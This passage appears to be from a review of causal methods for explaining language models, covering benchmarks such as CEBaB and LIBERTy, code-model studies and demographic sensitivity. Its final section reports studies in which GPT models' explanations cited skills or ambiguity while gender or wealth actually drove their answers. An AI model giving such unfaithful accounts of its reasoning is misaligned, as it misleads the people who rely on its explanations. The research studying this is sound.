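| Linear erasure (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Rewriting fell from first place to behind every matching method, and its order score was at chance level. Fine-tuned matching, which had been no better than random on CEBaB with one match, came first. The errors are not comparable across the two benchmarks because the explained models, classes and effect sizes all differ.

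The researchers could apply erasure to only three of the models, so a fair comparison with the last row uses only those models. For them, rewriting had an average error of 0.59 and an order score of 0.47 on the medical posts. Erasure was a little less accurate, and both methods ranked the concepts about as well as chance. Fine-tuned matching had an average error of 0.29 and an order score of 0.79 on the same cases.

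The averages also hide an oddly low order score of 0.10 for rewriting, with Llama-3.1 on the medical posts. Ties are a more likely explanation than backwards rankings, because without ties, reversing every ranking would give 0.90, which is better than any method managed on that dataset. If many rewrites left Llama's output unchanged, the estimated effects of two changes would often be equal, and a difference of zero matches neither a positive nor a negative one. Toker and colleagues do not discuss the score. Excluding Llama raises the average order score from 0.49 to 0.54 for rewriting and from 0.74 to 0.78 for fine-tuned matching.

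For GPT-4o's predictions on job applications, rewriting had the lowest error of any method, 0.43 compared with 0.50 for fine-tuned matching. Matching still had the better order score, 0.65 compared with 0.60.

Toker and colleagues also scored *global* explanations, which rank the concepts by their importance over a whole dataset. Random errors on single texts can cancel out in these rankings, and rewriting does better, with an average order score of 0.62. Fine-tuned matching scores 0.84. For GPT-4o, both methods score 0.95 on the nurse interviews, while on job applications rewriting scores 0.75 and matching 0.64. These scores are coarse because seven concepts make only 21 pairs, so reversing one pair changes the score by about 0.05.

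### Why the ranking changed

Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. On CEBaB, people and language models both make small edits that change one concept, so their edits have similar effects. On LIBERTy, the reference text also includes any other changes the causal model makes. A rewriter has to guess those changes, whereas matching uses texts that the same causal model produced.

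The success of T5 after training on human edits fits this account. The equations behind LIBERTy fit it too, because the researchers invented them and no rewriter has access to them. For example, the prompt for rewriting the nurse interviews includes the fact that gender affects the department, but not the direction of the effect. Language models newer than the Gemini 1.5 Pro used here may edit better, but they would still lack this information. The 500 texts available for matching do contain information about such relationships.

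Knowing the equations would not be enough to predict every individual effect either. The male nurse in the earlier example works in psychiatry, which implies that the noise in the equation for his department was between 0.6 and 1.6. A woman with the same noise would work in intensive care if it was below 1.1 and in psychiatry if it was higher. The noise has a mean of 0.2, and if the published 0.5 is its standard deviation, the probabilities are about 84% for intensive care and 16% for psychiatry. The correct department cannot be determined from the interview, so no method that uses only the text can reduce the error from 0.34 all the way to zero.

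But LIBERTy also favors matching, because GPT-4o wrote the original texts, the reference texts and all the candidate matches, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. If GPT-4o tends to mention leadership whenever an applicant has a higher social status, that habit affects both the reference effects and the matches. A careful rewrite that changes only the status would not reproduce this pattern, and LIBERTy would count the difference as an error.

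Other differences in the set-up also favour matching. Toker and colleagues average over three matches but use a single rewrite. The averaging probably explains only a small part of the gap of 0.21, since going from one match to ten on CEBaB lowered the error of the trained matching by 0.06. They also chose a prompt for the rewriter that did slightly worse than another in their own comparison. LIBERTy does not test the matching method that Gat and colleagues trained, so it does not show whether that method would keep its lead over other kinds of matching.

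The similarity between the best matching method and the explained models may matter more. Its embedding comes from a DeBERTa model fine-tuned to predict the same label as the explained models. These are its average errors, next to those of rewriting:

| Explained model | Fine-tuned matching | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.16 | 0.50 |
| Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | 0.48 | 0.58 |

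When the explained model is another DeBERTa trained for the same task, the embedding is nearly a copy of the model's own encoding. The advantage is much smaller for GPT-4o, so the method is likely to explain large general-purpose models less accurately than its average suggests.

Fine-tuned matching's success with DeBERTa is hard to explain, because an embedding trained on the label should tend to shrink the estimated effects. Small true effects alone do not account for the low error. On the nurse interviews, an estimate of no change would have an average L2 distance of roughly 0.4 or more, while fine-tuned matching has a mean error of only 0.11. Toker and colleagues do not test why its matches avoid this shrinkage.

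Some simple experiments could separate these explanations. If GPT-4o did the rewriting, any mismatch between GPT-4o's style and Gemini's would disappear. Drawing the candidates for matching from a different language model would remove the advantage matching gets from their current source. Separate scores for concepts that affect no other concept, such as a nurse's department, would also help. Changing one of these concepts requires no guess about mediators, so if rewriting still did badly, the cause would have to be the wording.

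CEBaB ranks methods by how well they predict a model's response when a person edits one aspect of a short restaurant review, while LIBERTy ranks them by how well they predict the response when a known causal model and GPT-4o regenerate the text with one concept changed. For now, rewriting is the better-supported choice for estimating the effect of a deliberate edit. The case for matching is strongest when the analyst wants the total effect, has many texts from the same source, and is explaining a model fine-tuned on them. Neither benchmark can show which method comes closer to what a real applicant or diner would have written in different circumstances, because nobody has those texts.

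### Newer work with other yardsticks

Later work in 2026 has not settled the disagreement. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) reuses LIBERTy's medical posts but does not score the earlier methods again. The researchers have the model being explained rewrite each post repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. They then infer a causal graph that leads from the concepts the model detects to its prediction. The same model checks the rewrites, and the researchers keep a rewrite only if the intended concept changed and no more than one or two others did.

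Because there is no correct graph to compare the result with, Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues test whether the direct causes of each variable in the graph predict it better than other sets of concepts do. This check is useful, but it does not measure the error of an estimated effect, since a concept can predict an output without influencing it. A model that misidentifies the concepts in a text could make the same mistake when it checks its own rewrites.

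*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has language models explain their own predictions by editing the input. It scores an edit by whether it reverses the prediction, how little it changes the text, and how much it overlaps with the words people marked as relevant. Whether an edit reverses a prediction does not show how large its effect is. With two classes, lowering a class's probability from 0.55 to 0.45 reverses the prediction, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.55 does not, even though the effect is four times as large.

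## What the estimates show about code models

Palacio and colleagues demonstrated do_code on seven treatments, using models that were small even by 2023 standards. They trained most of these models themselves on Java methods from GitHub. Some were recurrent networks, an older design that reads one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier ones. Others were versions of GPT-2 with 6, 12 or 24 layers. For an experiment on Python, they used CodeBERT, an existing masked language model. The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, but the researchers drew from them a general conclusion about correlation and causation that would also matter for newer models.

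These are their estimates for cross-entropy:

| Treatment | Association, GPT-2 | Effect, plain recurrent network | Effect, gated recurrent network | Effect, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 0.67 (distance) | −0.0003 | −0.00002 | −0.0002 |
| Removing comments | 0.25 (distance) | 0.0023 | 0.00003 | 0.0026 |
| Edit distance, type II clones | 0.45 (correlation) | 0.63 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Edit distance, type III clones | −0.14 (correlation) | −0.10 | 0.11 | −0.27 |
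| Number of layers | −0.49 (correlation) | Not estimated | −0.0058 | −0.0124 |

The distances are Jensen–Shannon distances between the two groups' losses. A gated network has extra parts that control how much of its summary it keeps at each step.

Bugs and the number of layers are two of the most natural explanations of a code model's performance, and Palacio and colleagues' arguments against them are unsound. For bugs, they write that finding no effect after a high correlation "confirms the presence of confounding bias". They make the same argument about the number of layers.

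### Bugs: a large distance and a tiny effect

The ATE is the difference between two means, in units of cross-entropy. The Jensen–Shannon distance has no units and measures how little two distributions overlap. The distance can therefore be large even when the means differ only slightly, especially if the analyst calculates it on bootstrapped values.

*Bootstrapping* means drawing many random samples from the data and recording a summary of each, usually the mean. The means of large samples vary very little, so the bootstrapped means of two groups can barely overlap even when the difference between the groups is trivial. Suppose the loss has a standard deviation of 1 bit across methods, buggy methods have an average loss 0.02 bits higher than fixed ones, and each group has 30,000 methods. If both distributions of losses are bell-shaped, the distance between them is below 0.01, but the distance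 between the distributions of their bootstrapped means is about 0.92.

Palacio and colleagues describe bootstrapping when they illustrate the distance with type III clones, but they do not say whether they also used it for bugs. Their results suggest that they did. For bell-shaped distributions of equal width, a distance of 0.67 between individual losses would put the two averages almost two standard deviations apart. But when they plot the individual losses for GPT-2, they observe that the losses for buggy and fixed methods are equally distributed.

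Their proposed confounder, the number of subwords, cannot explain the distance either. It is strongly correlated with cross-entropy (0.88 for GPT-2), but it barely differs between buggy and fixed code, with a Jensen–Shannon distance of only 0.06. If the difference in cross-entropy came only from the number of subwords, the two would be related in the same way in both groups, and the distance between the cross-entropies could be at most 0.06. Palacio and colleagues report that their other code measures also differ little between the groups, although they compare the measures one at a time.

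Some of the associations for single kinds of token are also unreliable. Palacio and colleagues report in their text a correlation of 0.998 between removing comments and GPT-2's predictions of operators, but their table gives 0.002. Four other figures also differ between the text and the table, and in all five cases the two values add up to 1. The measure must be reversed in either the text or the table, so readers cannot tell which kinds of token had the high association that the researchers attribute to confounding.

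There is no good evidence of confounding by length, and fixing a bug may have almost no effect on the loss over a whole method. Bugs could still impair code completion without changing that loss, because it also covers the repaired line. Suppose a bug makes the code after it 6 bits harder to predict, and the repair adds a check that itself takes 6 bits to predict. The repair would leave the loss over the whole method unchanged, even though the model would predict the code after the check better. To measure the effect on completion, an analyst should compare the loss only on tokens that follow the bug and appear in both versions.

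### Layers: a small slope over a long range

For GPT-2, the number of layers had a correlation of 0.725 with the probability of the correct token in the "blocks" category (such as brackets and semicolons), but the estimated causal effect was 0.018. Palacio and colleagues consider this effect close to zero and conclude that confounding produced the correlation.

The estimates for this treatment come from linear regression, which normally gives the effect of one additional layer. Going from 6 layers to 24 would then raise the probability by 18 × 0.018 = 0.32, a large improvement, and reduce cross-entropy by 0.22. If the three models were instead numbered 1, 2 and 3, the total increase in probability would be only 0.036.

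A correlation r and a regression slope b describe the same relationship in different units:

b = r × s_Y / s_T,

where s_Y and s_T are the standard deviations of the outcome and the treatment. If all three models ran on the same number of methods, s_T is about 7.5 layers. A slope of 0.018 and a correlation of 0.725 then imply that s_Y is about 0.19, an unremarkable spread for a probability. The two numbers are therefore consistent without any confounding.

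Palacio and colleagues suggest the size of the code methods as a confounder, but it cannot be one if each model ran on the same test methods. A difference in training could distort the comparison, for example if one model stopped training earlier than another.

The researchers also report confounding in almost all categories of token. They could not fit a linear model for eight of the ten categories and give no effect estimate for them. The other two are block tokens and a category called "extra". Each additional layer raised the probability of "extra" tokens by about 0.015 in both GPT-2 and the gated recurrent network. It also raised the probability of block tokens in GPT-2, but lowered it by 0.011 in the gated network.

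The same problem with units of measurement arises for layer width. For the gated network, the effect on block tokens was −0.000005 per added unit, which the researchers count as null. Going from the narrowest network (512 units) to the widest (2,048) adds 1,536 units, which would give an effect of about −0.008. That is still small, but the published figure makes it look much smaller.

### Clones and masked syntax

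The effects for type II clones, between 0.56 and 0.87, are by far the largest in the table, but they cannot be compared with the effects of bugs and comments. For clones, the treatment is an edit distance, and the effect is the change per unit of distance. The researchers do not state whether one unit is a single edit, which would make 0.6 a large effect, or whether they scaled the distance to run from 0 to 1, which would make 0.6 the effect of replacing the entire method.

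Palacio and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the claim in their summary that the effect is due to "the presence of Type II Clones in training data". They trained the models on one dataset and measured the loss on clones from another, and every test pair consisted of clones, so there was no comparison without them. At most, the result describes how the loss differs between two versions of the same code. The three models' agreement adds little support, because all three ran on the same 666 methods and any peculiarity of those methods would affect them all.

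For type III clones, which differ more, the sign of the effect changes from model to model. The researchers reasonably conclude that there is no consistent effect. Because the order of the methods in each pair is arbitrary, one would also expect noise to produce mixed signs.

In the Python experiment, CodeBERT filled in either the tokens of one syntactic type or the same number of random tokens. The effects on the Jaccard similarity between the original and completed syntax trees were all negative:

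| Hidden syntax | Effect on similarity |
|---|---|
| Comparison operators | −0.03 |
| Parameters | −0.05 |
| Names | −0.08 |
| `for` statements | −0.10 |
| `if` statements | −0.12 |
| Strings | −0.17 |

The meaning of a negative effect here depends on which kind of masking the researchers coded as 1, and they interpret it in two contradictory ways. In their results, they write that hiding random tokens did more damage than hiding syntactic ones. CodeBERT would then be better at restoring syntactic tokens than random ones, which doesn't support their conclusion that it fails to capture syntax. In their discussion, they write that it predicted syntactic tokens no better than random ones, which fits their conclusion but requires the opposite coding. Even if the coding were settled, the comparison would reflect how the two masks are spread over the code as well as how well CodeBERT captures syntax.

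### The wording of a prompt

Newer studies of code models more often vary the prompt. Rodriguez-Cardenas, Palacio and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Causal Study to Interpret Large Language Models for Source Code*, introduced a test dataset, Galeras, and used it to compare three ways of asking ChatGPT to complete a Python method. They collected code that programmers committed during 2022, to avoid methods ChatGPT had seen in training. The outcome was the Levenshtein similarity between the generated method and the real one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

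The control prompt asked ChatGPT to complete a method. A second prompt added that it should return only code and a complete method. A third used two messages that described the method and asked ChatGPT to remove comments and optimise the code. The average similarity was 0.40 for the control, 0.35 for the second prompt and 0.43 for the third. After adjusting for prompt size and features of the code, the researchers estimated that the second prompt lowered similarity by 5.1 percentage points relative to the control and the third raised it by 3.3.

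These estimates nearly equal the differences between the raw averages, as expected if all three prompts used the same methods, since there would then be no confounding to remove. Only propensity score matching produced different estimates, −3.7 and +6.9 points, and they returned to −5.2 and +3.3 when the researchers added a random variable that should have made no difference.

Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues conclude that the two-message prompt did better purely because of the information in it. The description of the method is a plausible reason, but the prompt also differed in its number of messages and in the request to clean up the code. Testing a prompt that adds only the description would separate its effect from the effects of the other two differences.

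The outcome is also a weak measure of quality. Under the two-message prompt, two other measures of similarity disagreed: BLEU fell from 0.444 to 0.42, while CodeBLEU rose from 0.441 to 0.469. The request for a complete method led ChatGPT to write many more declarations and loops than the real code contained, which lowers the similarity whether or not the code works. The researchers did not run the generated code on tests.

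### The parts of a prompt

Gupta and colleagues did run tests. In CodeSCM, they removed or reworded one part of a prompt at a time and recorded how many percentage points of accuracy the model lost. In this table, the first number in each cell is the loss from removing the part and the second is the loss from an edit meant to preserve its meaning:

| Part of the prompt | GPT-4 Turbo, HumanEval+ | GPT-4 Turbo, mMBPP+ | WizardCoder, HumanEval+ |
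|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 42.1 / 1.2 | 19.1 / 4.3 | 30.5 / 5.5 |
| Code header | 1.8 / 1.2 | 1.3 / 4.0 | 4.3 / 9.8 |
| Function name | 18.9 / 1.8 | 42.9 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.4 |
| Examples | 5.5 / 2.4 | 12.3 / 6.3 | 12.2 / 12.2 |
| Accuracy with the full prompt | 81.7% | 72.7% | 53.1% |

HumanEval+ and mMBPP+ are sets of 164 and 399 short Python problems. GPT-4 Turbo is an OpenAI model from early 2024, and WizardCoder is a smaller open model trained for code.

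The instruction mattered most on HumanEval+. For WizardCoder, replacing each example's equality with two inequalities lowered accuracy as much as deleting the examples. Inserting dead code also lowered its accuracy more than removing the header did. Differences of one or two points deserve less attention. GPT-4 Turbo's losses on HumanEval+ after meaning-preserving edits, for example, amount to only two to four problems.

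GPT-4 Turbo lost 42.9 points on mMBPP+ when it no longer had the original function name, a surprisingly large drop. The model may rely on the name to work out the task, but some of the loss may instead come from mismatched names. If the model defines a function under one name and the test calls another, the test crashes even if the code inside the function is correct. This would fit the change in errors. The share of failures in which the program crashed rose by 32 percentage points, while the share in which it gave wrong answers fell by 31.

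Gupta and colleagues also looked for signs that the models had memorised the benchmarks. After they replaced the function names with a standard one, GPT-4 Turbo still generated the original name in 11.5% of HumanEval+ problems and 7.2% of mMBPP+ problems. Llama-3-8B did so in 10.3% of HumanEval+ problems. This suggests memorisation, but a model could sometimes produce a name such as "is_palindrome" from the instruction alone. Comparing these rates with those on newly written problems, which no model could have memorised, would show how much this contributes.

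Their other evidence of memorisation is weaker. Without the instruction, GPT-4 Turbo still solved about 40% of HumanEval+. Gupta and colleagues argue that this should be impossible unless the model remembers the problem or infers the task from the function name. Inference may be enough to explain the result, since the prompt still contained the name and examples of correct outputs.

The results for Java were different. On 55 Java problems, removing the code header reduced GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy from 43.6% to zero, but inserting dead code raised accuracy by 18 points, or ten problems. The dead code made the model less likely to wrap its answer in an invented class, apparently by showing it the expected answer format. This explanation differs from the general interpretation of Gupta and colleagues, who treat the effect of a meaning-preserving edit as a sign of spurious learning.

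### Reasons for detecting a clone

An accurate model can still base its predictions on the wrong parts of the code. Abid and colleagues tested this for semantic clones by deleting the parts that people had marked as reasons for similarity or difference. They compared a specialised clone detector with CodeBERT, CodeT5 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For each model, they combined several measures of how the predictions changed into a score for agreement with human judgement. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the least accurate of the four models but had the highest agreement score.

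This shows that the more accurate model is not always the one that responds to edits as people expect. Four models are too few to show that accuracy and agreement are unrelated in general. A model may also score higher by answering "not a clone" whenever code looks incomplete.

### Misleading names

Renaming a variable is one of the cleanest interventions on code, because a program can do it consistently and check that nothing else has changed. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) renamed functions, parameters and local variables in several ways. One version used placeholders such as `func0` and `var1`, and another used names from an unrelated program, which suggested the wrong purpose. They tested the same samples with each set of names, so the differences in accuracy measure the effect of the names.

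In one task, the model chose between a correct description of the code and a description of the program that had supplied the misleading names. In another, it completed a function from HumanEval without seeing the description of the problem. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Model | Description: original | Description: placeholders | Description: misleading | Completion: original | Completion: placeholders | Completion: misleading |
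|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.8 | 81.4 | 52.4 | 66.9 | 65.4 | 55.5 |
| Llama 3 70B | 98.6 | 98.6 | 73.3 | 62.2 | 58.3 | 40.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 99.0 | 98.6 | 78.7 | 86.2 | 89.4 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.0 | 99.0 | 76.1 | 88.2 | 83.9 | 73.2 |

The choice of descriptions separates the effect of losing informative names from the effect of being misled by false ones, which a drop in accuracy alone would mix together. For three of the models, placeholders made almost no difference, so these models could recognise the right description without informative names. Misleading names still lowered their accuracy by 20 to 25 points, so the false names must have drawn them towards the wrong answer.

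In one case, a function that computes the mean absolute deviation received names such as `even_odd_count`. GPT-3.5 Turbo completed it by counting the even and odd numbers and returning the difference, although the existing first line computed an average. With placeholder names, it wrote the correct code.

Shen and colleagues call this "lexical overemphasis", meaning that the models give too much weight to names relative to the structure of the code. The right amount of weight is less clear. In the completion task, the model had no description of the problem, so the function's name was one of its few clues to what the programmer wanted. A person might also trust the name and suspect that the first line was a mistake. The choice of descriptions is better evidence of overemphasis, because the code was complete and only one description matched what it did.

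The researchers added a test in which the name should not matter. They selected 317 variables whose types a model could work out from nearby code, such as a variable that the program sets to an empty list. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most about three percentage points, sometimes upwards, and no difference from the original was statistically significant. They conclude that names matter less when the surrounding code determines the answer. This is plausible, but they renamed only one variable in this test and every eligible variable in the main tasks, so the smaller effect may partly reflect the smaller edit. Renaming one variable at a time in the main tasks, or all of them in this test, would make the comparison fairer.

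For code summaries, they did replace single names. The average score for overlap with a human-written summary was 16.8 after they replaced a function name, 18.5 for a parameter and 19.0 for a local variable. Function names appeared least often, so the number of replacements does not explain why their score was lowest. But a function name is often a short summary itself, and the score is higher when the model's summary shares more words with the human-written one.

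Shen and colleagues tried warning the models that names might be unreliable, showing them examples, and asking them to replace the names with placeholders before answering. These prompts recovered only part of the loss in summary quality. Training smaller models on code with placeholder names involved a trade-off. For example, CodeT5's score rose from 11.7 to 15.0 on code with misleading names but fell from 22.6 to 20.9 on the original code.

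These experiments, including the studies of bugs, comments and prompts, used models from 2024 or earlier, so their effect sizes should not be applied to the leading coding models of late 2026. People also use the models differently now. Shen and colleagues gave each model only a snippet, whereas a coding agent can run the program and see that `even_odd_count` returns an average deviation.

Vasson, Ognev and colleagues (2026) provide some related evidence from newer open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5. In *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?*, they trained probes on a model's internal representations to detect a variable's role, such as accumulating a total or keeping the best value so far. When an edit removed the role, the probes scored the original above the edited version in 81–88% of pairs. Giving the variable a neutral name hardly affected how well the probes worked.

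These models therefore encode what a variable does even when its name is uninformative, but they may not use that information when they predict code. When Vasson and colleagues altered the representations during code generation, they often changed the roles of variables in the output, but usually made the code incorrect. Among the alterations that left the code passing its tests, those along directions associated with roles had no clear overall advantage over those along random directions.

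## What the estimates show about models that read prose

Prose has no equivalent of a test suite, so researchers compare a model's responses with another standard, such as human ratings. As in the studies of code, the models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Restaurant reviews

Abraham and colleagues measured how edits to restaurant reviews changed BERT's predicted star rating, and how they changed the ratings people gave. These are the average changes in stars:

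| Aspect | Negative to positive: people | Negative to positive: BERT | Negative to no mention: people | Negative to no mention: BERT | No mention to positive: people | No mention to positive: BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 | 1.37 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 0.82 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

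When each of the four aspects changes from negative to positive, the sizes of the effects rank in the same order for people and BERT. The researchers call the two sets of effects well aligned and conclude that BERT has captured the real-world effects. But BERT responded about 45% more strongly than people to better service and about 37% more strongly to better ambiance.

Accuracy would not reveal a difference like this. In ordinary reviews, good food and good service tend to go together. If they always did, a classifier that used only the remarks about service would be exactly as accurate as one that used only the remarks about food. Editing only the remarks about service would distinguish the two, because the edit could change only the first classifier's predictions.

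Still, BERT may not overreact to service. On any fixed set of reviews, changing the service from negative to positive must have the same effect as changing it from negative to no mention and then to positive. For BERT, the two steps add up to 1.34 stars, close to the 1.42 for the direct change. For people, they add up to 1.44, far above the 0.98 for the direct change, so the human averages must come from different mixes of reviews.

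The human figures also combine the training and test data, while BERT's presumably come only from reviews outside its training set. The researchers put every group of texts with an unclear label into the training set, which leaves clearer cases for testing. BERT responds slightly less to service than people do, judging by the two-step sums. Computing both averages on the same pairs would show whether this difference holds.

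### Numbers and wording in arithmetic problems

Arithmetic provides a firmer standard, because a model's answer should change only when the correct result does. Stolfo and colleagues edited word problems in ways that either changed the result or preserved it, and tested 13 models ranging from small versions of GPT-2 to GPT-3. They used 437 templates with two numbers and 307 with three.

The two measures of effect can give very different impressions. One is the share of edits that change the model's top answer. GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters, changed its top answer almost as often when an edit preserved the correct result as when an edit changed it. The other is the relative change in the probability of the correct result. By this measure, the total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times their direct effect.

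The second measure divides by a probability that can be tiny. If an edit lowers the probability of the old result from 0.1 to 0.0001, the relative change is 999, even if the model's top answer was wrong before and after the edit. GPT-NeoX had therefore learned something about which results were plausible, but usually not enough to answer reliably.

Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, did much better on problems with two numbers. It changed its answer after only 17% of the edits that left the correct answer the same. With three numbers, the figure rose to 87%, which Stolfo and colleagues describe as brittleness.

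Much of that brittleness may be bad arithmetic. If the two answers agree in only 13% of pairs, the model answered both problems correctly in at most 13% of them. The measure does not distinguish a model misled by particular numbers from one that cannot add three numbers at once. The models also had to answer without written working, which makes three-number problems much harder.

To measure the effect of wording, the researchers replaced the text of a math problem with another text that calls for the same operation. In models without instruction tuning, this had a smaller effect than replacing the numbers with others that give the same result. In the largest GPT-3 models, replacing the text had the larger effect. However, the new text can tell an entirely different story, so the "wording" effect covers more than phrasing.

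A more stable model can also be less responsive to changes that should alter its answer. For example, a model that answered "10" to every problem would be perfectly stable but almost always wrong. Alpaca, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA 7B, changed its answer less often than LLaMA when the result stayed the same, but also less often when the result changed. The gap between the two effects was therefore nearly the same, at 9.0 percentage points for LLaMA and 9.5 for Alpaca.

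### Race, gender and age

Low sensitivity is just as ambiguous when the treatment is a person's race or gender. Toker and colleagues measured it on the synthetic texts in LIBERTy. Their score adds up the absolute changes in the class probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 2. These are the scores for job applications, with the effect of each concept on the hiring label in the structural causal model that generated the data:

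| Concept | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5, fine-tuned | Structural model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.522 | 0.636 |
| Gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| Age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.503 | 0.913 |
| Education | 0.679 | 0.437 | 0.799 | 1.357 |
| Work experience | 0.727 | 0.381 | 0.756 | 0.866 |
| Volunteering | 0.251 | 0.349 | 0.335 | 0.586 |
| Certificates | 0.227 | 0.329 | 0.425 | 0.599 |
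| Socioeconomic status | 0.237 | 0.336 | 0.354 | 0.209 |

GPT-4o and Llama-3.1 were not trained on these data. Toker and colleagues believe the two models respond weakly to demographic concepts because their developers designed the later stages of training to have this effect. That is plausible, but developers have no obvious reason to weaken a model's response to certificates, and GPT-4o was less than half as sensitive to them as the structural model was. It was also less than half as sensitive to volunteering, and only half as sensitive to education.

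In the structural model, race and gender act only through education and its consequences, so a screening model that gives less weight to education will also respond less to race and gender, even without training against bias. GPT-4o's score for race is 61% of its score for education, compared with 47% in the structural model. Its score for gender is 31% of its score for education, compared with 27% in the structural model. Only age has a lower score relative to education in GPT-4o than in the structural model, at 52% compared with 67%.

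The prompt may also have affected the results. It included instructions to reserve the top score for candidates who are "one of a kind", which could make every change to an application less likely to affect the score. It also included instructions to take demographic information into account, so the results may not show how GPT-4o behaves with a neutral prompt. A more direct test of the researchers' explanation would compare Llama-3.1 with the version that Meta released without the later training.

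The results for the nurse interviews, where the models predict workplace violence, are hard to reconcile with a general suppression of race. GPT-4o scored 0.724 for race, the highest of the five models and well above the structural model's 0.484. Its scores were far below the structural model's for gender (0.594 compared with 1.271) and age (0.300 compared with 1.154).

The high score for race does not show prejudice either, because changing a nurse's race often changes the nurse's department. GPT-4o's predictions were very sensitive to department, with a score of 1.203 compared with 1.232 in the structural model. The researchers code race from 0 to 3. In the structural model, each step raises the predicted level of violence by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 through department and lowers it by 0.2 directly, so the effects cancel. The researchers chose the direct effect and GPT-4o had no information about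 it, so its predictions could change with department without an offsetting change.

The same account explains the low score for gender. Being male raises the level of violence by 0.5 directly and by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 through department, so a model that responds only to department misses most of the effect. These calculations ignore rounding and some weaker paths. An analyst could check this by keeping only the pairs of interviews in which the department stayed the same.

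Even a genuinely low score would not show that a model is fair, because the score measures the size of a change in predictions but not its direction. Suppose that changing applicants from men to women moves 0.1 of the probability from the top class to the bottom class for every applicant, which gives a score of 0.2. The score would also be 0.2 if the change helped half of the applicants and harmed the other half by the same amount. Only the first model consistently favours men. If an employer interviews only the applicants the model rates highest, even a small consistent shift could exclude many women.

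A screening model that gave every applicant the same rating would have zero sensitivity to race and to everything else. A model that judged applicants only by their qualifications would still be sensitive to race in these data, because changing an applicant's race often changes their education too. The structural model's score is not a target either, because a screening model that matched it would reproduce the inequality that the researchers built into the data.

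Testing for discrimination between equally qualified applicants requires the direct effect of race, including its sign. Some people would also consider it unfair for race to affect hiring through unequal access to education. A more accurate estimate cannot resolve this disagreement about which effect matters morally.

The texts also limit the conclusions. One application describes its author as a "41-year-old Black/African American woman". Real applicants seldom state their race this way, but their names or schools may suggest it. A model that ignores an explicit statement of race might still respond to a name.

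### Comparing effects with the model's own explanation

A user could also ask a model to explain its answer. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such explanations mention the concepts that affected the answer. In its opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job, a 54-year-old man and a 26-year-old woman. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. With only the genders swapped, it chose the 54-year-old woman over the 26-year-old man in 70 of 100. Its explanations usually cited skills and age, but never gender.

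To find such cases automatically, the researchers have GPT-4o list the concepts in a question and write new versions of it. Each version removes one concept or changes its value, such as by swapping the genders of two people. The model being explained answers every version 50 times, writing out its reasoning before each answer. GPT-4o then reads the reasoning for the original question and records which concepts that reasoning presents as influential.

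The effect of a concept is the average *Kullback–Leibler divergence* between the answers to the changed versions and the answers to the original:

effect = (1/n) Σ_x′ Σ_y p(y | x′) log [p(y | x′) / p(y | x)].

Here x is the original question, x′ is one of its n changed versions, and y is an answer. The effect is zero if the probabilities of the answers stay the same and positive otherwise, so this measure doesn't show whether an answer became more or less likely either. In the nursing example, the 54-year-old's probability rises from 0.26 to 0.70, and the effect is 0.70 ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.74) = 0.42.

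Fifty answers are too few to use this formula directly. If an answer never occurred for the original question but occurred once for a changed version, the formula would divide by zero. Matton and colleagues therefore fit a *Bayesian hierarchical model*, which shares information between questions. For each answer y and a baseline answer b, it assumes

log [p(y) / p(b)] = α + βI,

where I is 1 for the changed version and 0 for the original. Each β comes from a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a spread that all concepts in the same category share. If changes to people's identities seldom affect the answers, the spread for that category will be small, and the model will treat an apparent effect in one question as probably noise. The mean is zero because the same concept may favour the first person in one question and the second person in another.

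A question's *faithfulness* score is the correlation, across its concepts, between each concept's effect and how often the explanations cite it. A perfect score is 1. Because a question has only a few concepts, a second hierarchical model pulls each question's correlation towards a shared average. This average is the score for the dataset.

The researchers used 30 ambiguous questions that Turpin and colleagues had adapted from BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, and 30 questions about patients from MedQA, a collection of medical exam questions. These are the scores, with 90% credible intervals:

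| Model | Social bias | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.81 (0.49 to 1.00) | Not run |

Matton and colleagues find it surprising that the less capable models gave more faithful explanations, but the intervals overlap so much that this ranking is uncertain. When the researchers resampled the social bias questions 1,000 times, the three larger models' average scores stayed in the same order, but these averages do not show how much the order varied from one sample to the next.

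The individual cases are more informative. One question describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. All three main models almost always answered that they could not tell, and the two GPT models explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the references to wealth, both GPT models often chose the man who had asked for help. The references to wealth therefore contributed to their refusal to choose, but their explanations left this out. Matton and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, which is a reasonable guess, but the experiment did not test it.

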